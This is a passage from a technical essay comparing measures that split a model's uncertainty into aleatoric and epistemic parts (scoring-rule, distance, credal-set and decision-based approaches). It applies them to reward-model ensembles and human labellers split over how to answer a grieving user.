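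In experiments, the results depended heavily on how well a model's assumptions suited the data. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense on data that suited it, two overlapping bell-shaped clusters. On CIFAR-10 it was second worst of the main methods, and methods that randomly disable parts of a neural network did best. The test becomes harder to run as ensembles grow, because each added member multiplies the number of possible combinations of predictions and most groups are left empty.

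Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. Within each group, the variance of the members' predictions should equal their average squared distance from the observed frequency. These two quantities always differ by the squared error of the average prediction, so the condition tests only whether the average prediction matches the frequency, and not the size of the spread. In the group with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 and a frequency of 0.6, the variance is 0.16 and the average squared distance is 0.17. The gap of 0.01 is the square of 0.6 − 0.5. With a frequency of 0.5, members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 pass, and so do members that both predict 0.5, although the epistemic variance is 0.16 for the first pair and zero for the second.

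An ensemble whose members share a bias can also pass the test. In the cycle of A, B and C, a developer would normally shuffle which response appears first, so the first response wins half the time overall. An ensemble that predicts 0.5 for every pair is then epistemically calibrated, even though each prediction is wrong by 40 percentage points.

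## Measures proposed as replacements

Many critics of the entropy and variance splits want to keep two kinds of uncertainty but measure them differently. To compare their proposals, suppose two ensembles predict whether people will choose the plain or the comforting reply about the father's diagnosis. In the agreeing ensemble, every member gives the plain reply, A, a probability of 0.5. In the divided ensemble, half the members give it 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both ensembles average 0.5.

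### Penalties for a wrong forecast

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, derive measures from penalties for inaccurate forecasts. A penalty is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability can do no better, on average, than to report it. The logarithmic penalty used to train reward models is proper. Let L(p) be the lowest average penalty anyone can achieve when the true choice probability is p. For an ensemble with average prediction q, the measures are

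total = L(q)

aleatoric = average of L(p(m))

epistemic = L(q) − average of L(p(m)).

Total uncertainty is the penalty the learner should expect now. Aleatoric uncertainty is the penalty it would still expect after learning the true choice probability, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. This gives the subtraction a meaning, which partly answers Wimmer and colleagues' objection to treating the total as a sum.

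With the logarithmic penalty, L is the entropy h and the result is the entropy split. With squared error, L(p) is p(1 − p) and the result is the variance split. The zero-one penalty, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, gives a new split in which L(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p. For each member of the divided ensemble, the best guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, but under the ensemble's average, any guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. The aleatoric part is therefore 0.1 and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.4.

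The zero-one version ignores any disagreement that leaves the favourite unchanged. If two members give A a 0.6 and a 0.9 probability of being preferred, both would guess A, so the epistemic part is zero, while the entropy split gives 0.09 bits. The zero-one version suits a developer who only wants to name the winner, but it suits a reward model badly, because the size of the lead affects what the language model learns, and these members put A ahead by 0.4 and 2.2 points.

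Which penalty to use therefore depends on the task. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that no measure is best for everything. They found that when a system can decline to answer, the measure should ideally use the same penalty that scores the system's answers. Mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the measure based on the zero-one penalty was consistently best at choosing which examples to label. But Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the optimal strategies for these last two tasks differ from the usual epistemic scores. A measure can do well on them without better capturing what the learner doesn't know.

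The choice of penalty also determines which axioms hold. L is concave for every proper penalty, so spreading a belief out around the same mean never lowers the epistemic part. Under the logarithmic and squared penalties, spreading always raises it, as the strict A3 requires, so these penalties can't satisfy A2. The zero-one penalty meets only the weak A3 and still fails A2, since it gives 0.5 to a belief divided between 0 and 1 but only 0.25 to the uniform belief. Of the three, only squared error satisfies A5. Computing any of the three measures for an ensemble takes only a few averages.

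*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* uses the squared penalty to extend variance to outcomes that are not numbers, such as melanoma and lymphoma. The paper treats each label as a yes-or-no question, splits the variance of each answer into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and adds up each part across the labels. The values for individual labels can also be useful. On one scan of a cancer patient, the model had little uncertainty about melanoma but a lot of both kinds about lymphoma and lung cancer, so a hospital could ask its experts to annotate more examples of only those two.

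The summed variances satisfy A0, A1, A3, A4 and A5, but only the total satisfies A2. In tests on unfamiliar images, they performed about as well as mutual information. For a choice between two replies, the method adds nothing to the ordinary variance split, because "Was A chosen?" and "Was B chosen?" have the same variance and the sum is exactly twice that split. It could help where people choose among three or more replies.

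### Distances from certainty

*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification: A Distance-Based Approach* measures how far a belief would have to move to become free of one kind of uncertainty, or of both. If a belief is pictured as sand lying along a line from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distance between two beliefs is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves.

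For the divided ensemble, half the sand lies at 0.1 and half at 0.9.

- To remove all uncertainty, someone must move all the sand to 0 or all of it to 1. Moving it to 1 means carrying half of it 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so the total uncertainty is 0.5.
- To remove the aleatoric part, it is enough to move each grain to the nearer end, where the outcome is certain even if the learner doesn't know which end is right. Every grain moves 0.1, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.1.
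- To remove the epistemic part, all the sand must end up at a single point, wherever that is. The best choices lie between the two piles and cost 0.4 on average.

In general, the epistemic part is the average distance of the predictions from their median.

The proposal responds to the charge that mutual information violates A3 and A5. The distance paper lists nine criteria and proves that the Wasserstein version meets them all. One criterion reverses part of A2 by requiring epistemic uncertainty to be highest when the belief is split evenly between 0 and 1. The paper acknowledges that this contradicts Wimmer and colleagues. Under this criterion, ranking the two-point belief above the uniform belief is correct and no longer a problem, so the measure keeps that ranking and assigns them 0.5 and 0.25, respectively.

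The new list also drops A4 as Wimmer and colleagues stated it, and the measure fails that axiom for lopsided beliefs. If three members predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.40. Adding 0.05 to each prediction brings their average closer to 0.5, which under A4 should not lower the aleatoric part, but it falls to 0.38.

The aleatoric and epistemic distances need not sum to the total distance either. With members at 0.6 and 0.8, the total and the aleatoric part are both 0.3, and the epistemic part is 0.1. The zero-one penalty gives the same total and aleatoric values but an epistemic part of zero, because knowing which member is right would not change the guess. The distance measure does reflect the difference between the members, but its epistemic part can no longer be read as the expected reduction in penalty from learning which member is right.

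The calculation is easy when an ensemble compares two replies. If there are more outcomes and the belief is a Dirichlet distribution (the usual choice for probabilities over several categories), the aleatoric part requires simulation and the epistemic part requires a small optimisation.

### Ranges of probability

All of these measures assume that the learner can weight the possible choice probabilities. A credal set instead contains every probability the learner has not ruled out, without weighting them. For two replies, it is a range from a lower bound a to an upper bound b.

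Hofman and colleagues (2024) argue that weights are a poor way to express ignorance, because a belief that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. For example, a learner might consider every lead of A over B from −10 to +10 points equally likely. After conversion to choice probabilities, 78% of its belief lies below 0.1 or above 0.9, so a belief chosen to express ignorance about the scores becomes a strong belief that people agree. A range avoids this problem because the lowest lead converts to the lowest probability and the highest lead to the highest.

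The simplest way to get a credal set is to take the lowest and highest predictions of an ensemble and include everything between them. For the divided ensemble, this gives the range from 0.1 to 0.9, which contains 0.5 even though no member predicted it.

*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) offers a more principled construction, based on how well each model explains the data compared with the best one. Suppose the answers split 50–50, and we keep every choice probability that makes this split at least a tenth as likely as the best-fitting probability does. The range is then 0.39 to 0.61 with a hundred answers, and 0.47 to 0.53 with a thousand. If the cut-off is a half instead of a tenth, the range for a hundred answers narrows to 0.44 to 0.56. The data don't determine the cut-off, so the width of the range partly reflects the developer's choice. The paper adds that, for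 a neural network, it is hard to represent the set of acceptable models and to work out which predictions they allow.

Researchers disagree about how to turn a range into numbers. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) examines two older methods, both of which use the highest entropy in the range as total uncertainty. One takes the lowest entropy as the aleatoric part and the difference between the highest and lowest as the epistemic part. For the divided ensemble, this gives 1.00 bits of total uncertainty, 0.47 aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic, the same as the entropy split.

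However, the gap is a strange measure of ignorance because equally wide ranges can have very different gaps. The gap is 0.03 bits for the range from 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.41 bits for the range from 0.1 to 0.3. Entropy is almost flat near 0.5, so the learner can estimate precisely how noisy the answers are without determining which reply people favour.

The other method generalises the Hartley measure, which is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that remain possible. For two replies, the generalised measure equals the width of the range, b − a. In the divided ensemble's range, replies A and B each have a probability of at least 0.1. The remaining 0.8 could go to either reply, so it is the epistemic part. Subtracting it from the total of 1 leaves 0.2 as aleatoric. *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure* (2023) examines whether size in this sense works in general. According to González-García,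 Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, volume is of limited use when there are more than two outcomes.

González-García and colleagues also object to obtaining either part by subtraction, because the remainder has no meaning of its own. They define all three separately, using the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For two replies, this produces

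total = the smaller of b and 1 − a

epistemic = (b − a) / 2

aleatoric = the range of values that the smaller of p and 1 − p takes between a and b.

For the divided ensemble, the total is 0.9, because whichever reply the learner picks could have a 0.9 probability of being wrong. The epistemic part is 0.4. The paper deliberately gives the aleatoric part as a range, from 0.1 to 0.5. To report one number, a developer would have to choose among the probabilities in the set.

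These measures satisfy different axioms, written for sets. Total and epistemic uncertainty are both bounded and continuous, and neither decreases when the set grows. Epistemic uncertainty also stays the same when the whole range shifts, as in A5. A belief divided between 0 and 1 and a uniform belief both have the range from 0 to 1, so both get the maximal value. This removes the earlier conflict over A2, but only because the set discards the difference between the two beliefs.

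Discarding the weights also makes the result sensitive to a single bad model. If 99 members predict 0.5 and one predicts 0.9, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.9 and the epistemic part is 0.2, half its value for the divided ensemble. The variance of the predictions is only 0.0016, a hundredth of the divided ensemble's 0.16. González-García and colleagues acknowledge this problem but attribute it to the set, not the measures. It is still a serious problem for reward models, because the spread of Gleave and Irving's ensemble tracked the actual error only weakly.

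In the experiments, the new epistemic measure did about as well as the Hartley measure at picking out cases to reject, and clearly better than the entropy gap. It took 0.004 seconds on average, while the other two took about nine seconds each. The work of computing the Hartley measure roughly triples with each added category. These differences in speed don't matter for two replies, because each measure then takes one line of arithmetic.

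### A term for shared error

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* explains why so many measures can coexist, and adds a term that the others lack. Ordinary evaluation draws an outcome from the true distribution and scores the model's forecast. Subjective risk swaps the roles: it draws an outcome from the model's forecast and scores the true probability. The result is high when the model expects outcomes that rarely happen. Averaged over an ensemble, it splits into three parts, which for squared error are

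(q − true probability)² + variance of the predictions + average of p(m)(1 − p(m)).

The first term, bias, is new, and the last two are the familiar epistemic and aleatoric terms. Both ensembles have the same average prediction, so they have the same bias, which is zero if the true choice probability is 0.5 and 0.16 if it is 0.9.

An ensemble of Bradley–Terry models trained on the cycle of A, B and C is an example. Its members all predict 0.5 where the truth is 0.9, so the variance is zero and the aleatoric term is 0.25. Neither includes the squared bias of 0.16. Jiménez and colleagues would count this bias as epistemic uncertainty that ensembles miss, while *Subjective Risk Decomposition* treats measuring it as a check against reality, separate from uncertainty. Both sides accept that nobody can compute the bias from the ensemble alone, so a developer gains little from settling what to call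 it.

The paper's more damaging point about the names is that they depend on how the developer plans to use the ensemble. If the developer will deploy one member chosen at random, the disagreement between members counts as epistemic, because it is uncertainty about which model will be in use. If the developer will deploy the average of all the members, the same disagreement becomes part of the entropy of a single forecast and counts as aleatoric. For the divided ensemble, switching to the average would raise the aleatoric part from 0.47 bits to 1 bit without any change in the models or the data.

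Apart from the bias, the decomposition takes no extra computation. Which axioms it satisfies depends on the penalty. It resembles the decision-theoretic account in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, which also starts from a loss rather than a list of properties.

### The two ensembles under each measure

| Measure | Agreeing ensemble: total / aleatoric / epistemic | Divided ensemble: total / aleatoric / epistemic |
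|---|---|---|
| Entropy split (logarithmic penalty) | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Variance split (squared penalty) | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.09 / 0.16 |
| Label-wise variance, summed | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.18 / 0.32 |
| Zero-one penalty | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.10 / 0.40 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.10 / 0.40 |
| Credal set, highest and lowest entropy | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.47 / 0.53 |
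| Credal set, Hartley measure | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.20 / 0.80 |
| Credal set, González-García and colleagues | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 | 0.90 / 0.10 to 0.50 / 0.40 |
| Subjective risk, squared error, true probability 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.09 / 0.16 |

Under all nine measures, the agreeing ensemble has no epistemic uncertainty and the divided one has a good deal, though the amount varies. Among the measures whose parts add up to the total, the epistemic share for the divided ensemble ranges from 53% to 80%, so a threshold tuned for one measure would give wrong results with another. Only the last of the credal measures gives the divided ensemble a higher total uncertainty than the agreeing one. A developer who just wants to know which ensemble has more epistemic uncertainty about the choice probability could use any of the nine.

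### What the choice probability leaves out

Hofman and colleagues (2024) assume that each outcome has a "ground-truth" probability, which a model's prediction estimates. The label-wise paper and the distance paper make the same assumption. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, notes that anyone who knew the exact distribution of labels for a case would therefore have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several labels remained possible.

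Suppose a developer has collected so many answers about the father's diagnosis that the choice probability is known to be 0.5. Each measure depends only on the belief about that probability, which is now a single point at 0.5 whether the labellers clicked carelessly, belong to two opposed groups or cannot rank the replies. Each measure therefore gives the same result in all three cases, shown in the table's middle column. No other penalty, distance or type of set could distinguish the cases if it used only that belief.

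In these papers, a credal set such as the range from 0.1 to 0.9 contains the probabilities that the learner has not yet ruled out. It doesn't describe how widely the public's views vary, although a range could be used for that. With enough answers, the range shrinks to 0.5 even if half the labellers would always choose A and the other half never would.

Defenders of the distinction can reply that a measure of uncertainty was never meant to explain its cause. A thermometer reading of 39 degrees is correct whether flu or malaria caused the fever. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) supports this reply. Experimental physicists call an uncertainty statistical or systematic according to its source, whereas "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe its nature, and the paper warns against matching one pair of terms with the other. On this view, the measures are right about the 50–50 case because nothing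 remains to be learned about the choice probability, and why it is 0.5 is a separate question.

This succeeds as a defence of the formulas, but it is harder to reconcile with how researchers introduce the terms. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as two different sources, and give "statistical" and "systematic" as synonyms for them. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* says that it is often crucial to identify where uncertainty comes from, then lists randomness, omitted variables and measurement errors together as origins of the aleatoric part. Careless clicks resemble measurement errors, while the user's reason for asking and the labeller's group are omitted variables. The paper advises that collecting more data is futile when only aleatoric uncertainty remains. This is true of collecting more answers of the same kind, but not of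 asking the user a question or recording who chose what.

If defenders of the distinction give up the claim about sources of uncertainty, an aleatoric share of 100% means only that nobody with the same information could predict a random labeller's answer better than a coin toss. It doesn't show that the labellers made mistakes, or that both replies are equally good for a grieving user.

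## What it means for uncertainty to be reducible

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that further information can reduce, but this definition doesn't specify which information. A developer who can only buy more anonymous votes on the two replies to the grieving user will never predict the next vote better than a coin toss, but one who can also ask the user what they meant might do much better. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, whose survey organises the field around this definition, concede that it looks blurry on closer inspection and ask what "reducible" means.

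### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, collected the definitions in use and found that several contradict one another. They list four for epistemic uncertainty alone:

- how many models the learner still thinks fit the data
- how much the plausible models disagree about the outcome
- how far a case lies from the training examples
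- whatever is left of the total after subtracting the aleatoric part.

The dispute over a belief split between 0 and 1 arises because one side counts models and the other measures how much they disagree. Measuring distance from the training examples can give a different answer from either. An unusual message may be far from anything in the training data, and so count as epistemically uncertain, even if every model in an ensemble makes the same prediction about it.

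The main conflict between definitions of aleatoric uncertainty is over whether it means the error that the best model in a class still makes or the true variance of the outcome at each point. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. Even with unlimited data, the best straight line misses the curve. This error is aleatoric under the first definition but not the second, because a curved model would remove it.

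The same conflict affects reward models. For the cycle of preferences that no Bradley–Terry model can represent, the aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit under the best-in-class definition and 0.47 bits under the pointwise definition. The other 0.53 bits are aleatoric under the first definition and epistemic under the second, although the people, the data and the model are the same.

Bengs and colleagues hold that all epistemic uncertainty should disappear as the sample grows without limit. The 0.53 bits would remain, so by that criterion they are not epistemic. But a developer could switch to a more flexible model, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman also regard as a way of reducing uncertainty, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* accordingly counts this kind of error as epistemic. The classification matters in practice because a developer who treats the 0.53 bits as noise has no reason to look for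 a better model.

Even the pointwise variance depends on how much the developer records about each point. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when plotted by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. *JUCAL* makes the general point that more examples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more features per example reduce aleatoric uncertainty. "Irreducible" is therefore a poor name for aleatoric uncertainty.

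Extra features reduce uncertainty only on average. Suppose 80% of labellers choose the plain reply in some comparison, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Half the labellers are doctors, who all choose the plain reply, and 60% of the others choose it too. Knowing a labeller's profession lowers the average entropy to 0.49 bits, but the entropy for a labeller who isn't a doctor rises to 0.97 bits.

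*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that people confuse where uncertainty comes from with whether it can be reduced. Different annotator guidelines can reduce variation in human answers, even though this variation comes from the data and is therefore often assumed to be irreducible. Conversely, more data will not reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters if the system doesn't represent that uncertainty. An earlier blog version of Kirchhof and colleagues' paper, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, accordingly adds two approaches that don't use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". One lists the sources of uncertainty, and the other picks a measure for each task.

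### A modeller's choice

Some engineers define the two kinds of uncertainty relative to the modeller. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (their spelling of aleatoric) if the modeller doesn't. The label then depends on what somebody intends to work on. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) similarly calls the distinction a decision about where to stop refining, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) says reducibility depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

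Kirchhof and colleagues apply the argument to a chatbot. Suppose the right answer to a user's question depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. No model could reduce the uncertainty given only the conversation so far, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask a follow-up question, so the uncertainty also looks epistemic. One could object that a follow-up question doesn't reduce the original uncertainty, because it replaces the conversation with a longer one that has its own, lower uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues think both readings are defensible. On Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view, the uncertainty is epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions, and then aleatoric unless it finds another one to ask.

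A chatbot is a harder case than a table of data. Adding a column to a table changes the kind of input the model receives, so it's unsurprising if the uncertainty is then classified differently. But a chatbot's input is a string of text both before and after the question.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an experiment could reduce, so whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the experiments available. Even the coin toss is aleatoric only by convention, since somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. They also point out a contradiction in a 2024 method by Hou and colleagues, which measures how much a clarification would lower the entropy of an answer. If labellers are split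 evenly over the reply about the father's diagnosis, but 95% would agree once they knew why the user was asking, a clarification would lower the entropy from 1 bit to 0.29. Hou and colleagues call the 0.71-bit difference aleatoric because the ambiguity is in the data, but they also recommend asking the user to clarify, which would reduce it.

Convention accounts for only some aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* treats a die as random only relative to a description that leaves out its exact motion. But in standard quantum mechanics, no richer model would predict when an atom will decay. The word "aleatoric" therefore covers both uncertainty that nobody plans to reduce and uncertainty that nobody could reduce. A developer who has only counted labellers' votes can call the uncertainty about their labels aleatoric in the first sense, but has no evidence that it is aleatoric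 in the second.

This doesn't make the labels arbitrary. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider them useful, and warn that a modeller who mislabels uncertainty may overlook how it links events. Suppose a chatbot sends the plain reply in 100 conversations like this one, each time with a 50% chance that it is the wrong reply. If the chances are independent, the number of wrong replies will probably be within ten of 50. If the 50% instead reflects ignorance of one shared fact, such as whether grieving people in general want direct answers, then either all 100 replies are wrong or none are. The expected number of wrong replies is 50 in both cases, but in the second case the developer is taking a far larger risk and should find out the shared fact first.

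*Treatment of Uncertainty*, from the National Academies Press, describes a method for analysing earthquake hazards that keeps aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate throughout. According to the same source, handling uncertainty can be expected to take up much of the work in any such analysis. Kirchhof and colleagues would also keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for training and for choosing which data to label, as long as researchers define what they mean by them.

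### Starting from a decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues, replaces the two terms with quantities that depend on three explicit choices. The first is a decision and a loss, which measures how bad each action would be in each possible situation.

Suppose a chatbot can send a plain reply or a comforting one, and the right choice depends on whether the user wants information or comfort. The right reply has a loss of 0. A developer assigns a loss of 4 to a plain reply when the user wants comfort, and 1 to a comforting reply when the user wants information. If both wishes are equally likely, the plain reply has an expected loss of 2 and the comforting reply 0.5, so the chatbot should send the comforting one.

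Uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action, here 0.5. This definition extends the measures based on forecasting penalties to any decision. An even split also needn't be the most uncertain case. With these costs, uncertainty is highest when there is an 80% chance that the user wants information, and both replies then have an expected loss of 0.8.

The remaining choices are a way of collecting data, which Bickford Smith and colleagues call a policy, and a method of learning from that data. Given these, the developer can calculate

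reduction from particular data = uncertainty now − uncertainty after learning from them

expected reduction = the average of this over the data the policy would produce.

A particular answer can raise uncertainty, in which case the reduction is negative. If the policy is to ask the user, and the user answers truthfully, the expected reduction is 0.5, because the chatbot will then know which reply to send. The question is worth asking if the user's time and annoyance amount to less than 0.5. If the policy is to collect another hundred votes that carry no information about what this user wants, the expected reduction is zero.

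If a developer could follow the policy forever, total uncertainty would split into a reducible part, which is the expected reduction in that limit, and an irreducible part, which is the uncertainty that would remain on average. This definition also handles the cycle of A, B and C. The extra 0.53 bits are irreducible for a developer who will only ever fit Bradley–Terry models and reducible for one who will fit a richer model. These statements don't conflict because each specifies a learning method.

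Such a split can be relative without being subjective. Speed is also relative, but others can measure it once someone specifies the reference frame.

 

Bickford Smith and colleagues identify special cases in which the way data is collected doesn't matter, such as an exact Bayesian learner whose model is correct and whose policy eventually covers every kind of input. Any error in the model or the updating can make it matter again. Since nobody has infinite data, they advise developers to worry less about the full split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty and to estimate how far a realistic amount of new data would reduce uncertainty.

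All of this concerns what the developer expects, and those expectations can be wrong. If nearly every user who sends such a message wants information, a 50% belief is wrong, however carefully the developer computes its expected loss. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat the comparison of beliefs with reality as separate from uncertainty, whereas *Subjective Risk Decomposition* includes it in a single total through a bias term.

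### Why mutual information misjudges the long run

Bickford Smith and colleagues treat mutual information as an estimate of how far the entropy of a prediction will eventually fall. The estimate can be poor because it relies on the learner's current beliefs to predict future data.

For the earlier learner with a uniform belief and no votes yet, 0.28 bits of the 1 bit total are mutual information. Unlimited votes would reduce the entropy by the full bit if everybody would choose the same reply, and by nothing if people are evenly split. The 0.28 figure is an average over all the splits to which the learner gives some probability, so the actual reduction may be far from it.

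The same number is a much better forecast of how much the learner will learn about the choice probability from the next vote. In this example it is exactly right, because the learner's belief narrows by 0.28 bits whether the vote goes to A or to B, whatever the true probability is.

In simulations with between 1 and 1,000 observations, Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise found that mutual information tracked the short-run reduction in uncertainty more closely than the long-run reduction. This helps explain why, in their experiments on choosing data to label, selecting examples by mutual information produced better models even though total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. When labels are chosen a few at a time, it is more useful to estimate how much the next few will reduce uncertainty. They don't claim that the pattern holds everywhere, and they note that targeting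 the predictions a developer cares about, instead of the model's parameters, can work better still.

### More data and different data

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the standard measure and the standard definition can contradict each other. The same construction applies to the grieving user. Suppose every training comparison uses the original message, on which each vote is a coin toss. Suppose also that if the user added "I keep blaming myself", all labellers would choose the same reply, but the learner cannot predict which. A single vote on the longer message would be enough for it to predict their choice, while a million more votes on the original would not help.

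The entropy split counts this whole bit as epistemic, because anyone who knew the labellers' rule would have no uncertainty. But the bit isn't epistemic if that term means uncertainty that more training data would remove. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how new data is acquired, and divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove.

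One can object that "reducible" always meant reducible by some kind of data. Young replies that this concedes the point, and that working systems follow the narrower reading when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same kind of data. If the right examples are rare in that data, collecting more helps only if the sample is large enough to contain some. For example, if one comparison in 10,000 has the extra sentence, a sample of several hundred will probably contain none and so help very little.

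An ensemble may not reveal the problem. Young tested a noisier version, in which the chance of one outcome is either 0.9 or 0.1 and the training data don't determine which. The correct epistemic term is 0.53 bits, the same as for the divided ensemble. As training went on, the estimate from eight networks fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005, because each network learned to predict 0.5. A developer would have seen the agreeing ensemble when the evidence justified the divided one. This collapse occurs when training fully determines the best prediction. When it doesn't, Young shows for linear models that the disagreement depends on how widely the engineer spread the starting values, which again need not reflect what the learner doesn't know.

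### Five ways to learn about an even split

In the 50–50 case, a developer could collect more anonymous votes, record who cast each vote, ask one person to make the same comparison several times, ask the user for context, or give labellers time to reflect. The table shows which of these would let the developer predict a labeller's choice better than a coin toss, depending on what caused the split.

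| Way of learning more | Careless clicks | Opposed groups | Two values, neither outweighing the other | Missing fact about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More anonymous votes | No | No | No | No |
| Votes tagged by person | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Repeated questions to one person | No | Yes, for that person | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| A question about context | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
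| Time to reflect | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No |

More anonymous votes would only confirm that the choice probability is close to 0.5, which is true under all four explanations. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026), on how people label feelings in text, carefully limits the term "aleatoric" to the uncertainty that further annotation "under the same protocol" cannot remove. The other four rows of the table are changes of protocol.

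Tags help if the same people also vote on other comparisons. A labeller who regularly prefers blunt answers when a question is sad will probably choose the plain reply here, so tags can reveal opposed groups, and the entropy of a known labeller's vote falls towards zero. But a tag can make people's votes predictable without showing the reasons for them. One labeller may habitually read such messages as requests for information, which is a view about the user rather than about honesty. Another may be unable to rank the replies and always pick the shorter one.

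Repeating the question separates stable answers from unstable ones. If each of a hundred labellers picks between two answers at random each time, only about six will give the same answer five times in a row, whereas all hundred will if they have settled views. If they are torn, the number could be anywhere in between, since they may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Varied answers also don't show whether a labeller is torn or careless.

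Asking the user why they want to know, and showing labellers the answer, can supply a missing fact, but it may also change the votes of labellers who disagreed for a different reason. If the user insists on hearing the truth, a labeller who puts comfort first might choose the plain reply, and so might one who was torn. A lopsided vote on the longer message therefore doesn't prove that a missing fact explained the even vote on the shorter one.

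Giving labellers time to reflect is the natural remedy for haste, but it works only if they would have reached a shared view by reading properly. It could instead reveal opposed groups. Reflection won't supply a missing fact, although more labellers may notice that they need one. If labellers are torn between honesty and kindness, reflection might end the conflict or deepen it, and it may not lead to a single endpoint. None of the five methods is sure to help with this kind of conflict.

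### Learning a view and changing it

Kirchhof and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the true distribution of answers stays the same throughout the chatbot's conversation. That assumption is reasonable for a film's release date but less safe for preferences, because asking people what they think, or giving them time to think, can change their minds.

Suppose half of the labellers would choose the plain reply, and the developer shows everyone a note about the importance of honesty. If 90% now choose it, the entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47. It falls by the same amount whether the note helped people to recognise what they already believed or persuaded them. The annotator guidelines that *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* mentions raise the same difficulty, since telling labellers always to answer direct questions would make them nearly unanimous without revealing anything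 about their own views. A developer who judged questions only by how much they reduced entropy would favour leading questions.

Bickford Smith and colleagues' account can accommodate this if the developer specifies which view is the target. What a labeller would have chosen before the note and what they will choose after it are separate unknowns, and the note may greatly reduce uncertainty about the later choice without changing uncertainty about the earlier one. Subtracting one uncertainty from the other therefore doesn't measure learning.

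The developer could randomly assign labellers to receive a note in favour of honesty, a note in favour of kindness, or just extra time. If the labellers who receive a note move towards the value it favours, the notes are influencing them. If all three groups end up favouring the same reply, it is more plausible that the notes and extra time uncovered a view the labellers already shared, though a common pressure, such as a wish to please the developer, could have the same effect.

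The test is hardest to interpret for labellers who had not ranked the replies at all, because any ranking they report is one they formed while answering the question. Reflection can also make a labeller less decided. Someone who quickly clicked on the plain reply may think about the user's grief and no longer be able to choose. The developer is then less able to predict the next click, but knows more about what the labeller values.

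## What choice records can and cannot reveal

If a hundred labellers split evenly between two replies to the grieving user, they might each waver between the replies, or half might consistently prefer one and half the other. A developer might reasonably average out the wavering, but people with opposite settled views may need different replies. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to know how much of the variation lies within each person and how much between people.

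Suppose person i chooses A with probability p_i, and let p be the average of these probabilities over the population. A vote from a randomly selected person has variance

p(1 − p) = E[p_i(1 − p_i)] + Var(p_i),

where E stands for the average over people. The first term on the right is the variance within people, which is large if individuals often give different answers to the same question. The second is the variance between people, which is large if some of them lean strongly towards A and others towards B.

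The algebra is the same as in the variance split, with people in place of ensemble members. But while more votes should bring the ensemble members' predictions closer together if they differ because data are scarce, counting more votes does not reduce disagreement among people who hold opposite views.

### One vote from each person

If everybody in a population chooses A with probability 0.5, all the variance is within people, and the formula gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. If half the people always choose A and the other half never do, all the variance is between people, and the formula gives 0.25 = 0 + 0.25.

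Suppose a developer collects one anonymous vote from each of many randomly selected people. In either population, each vote goes to A with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Any sequence of votes is therefore equally likely in both populations, and no statistical test can distinguish the two.

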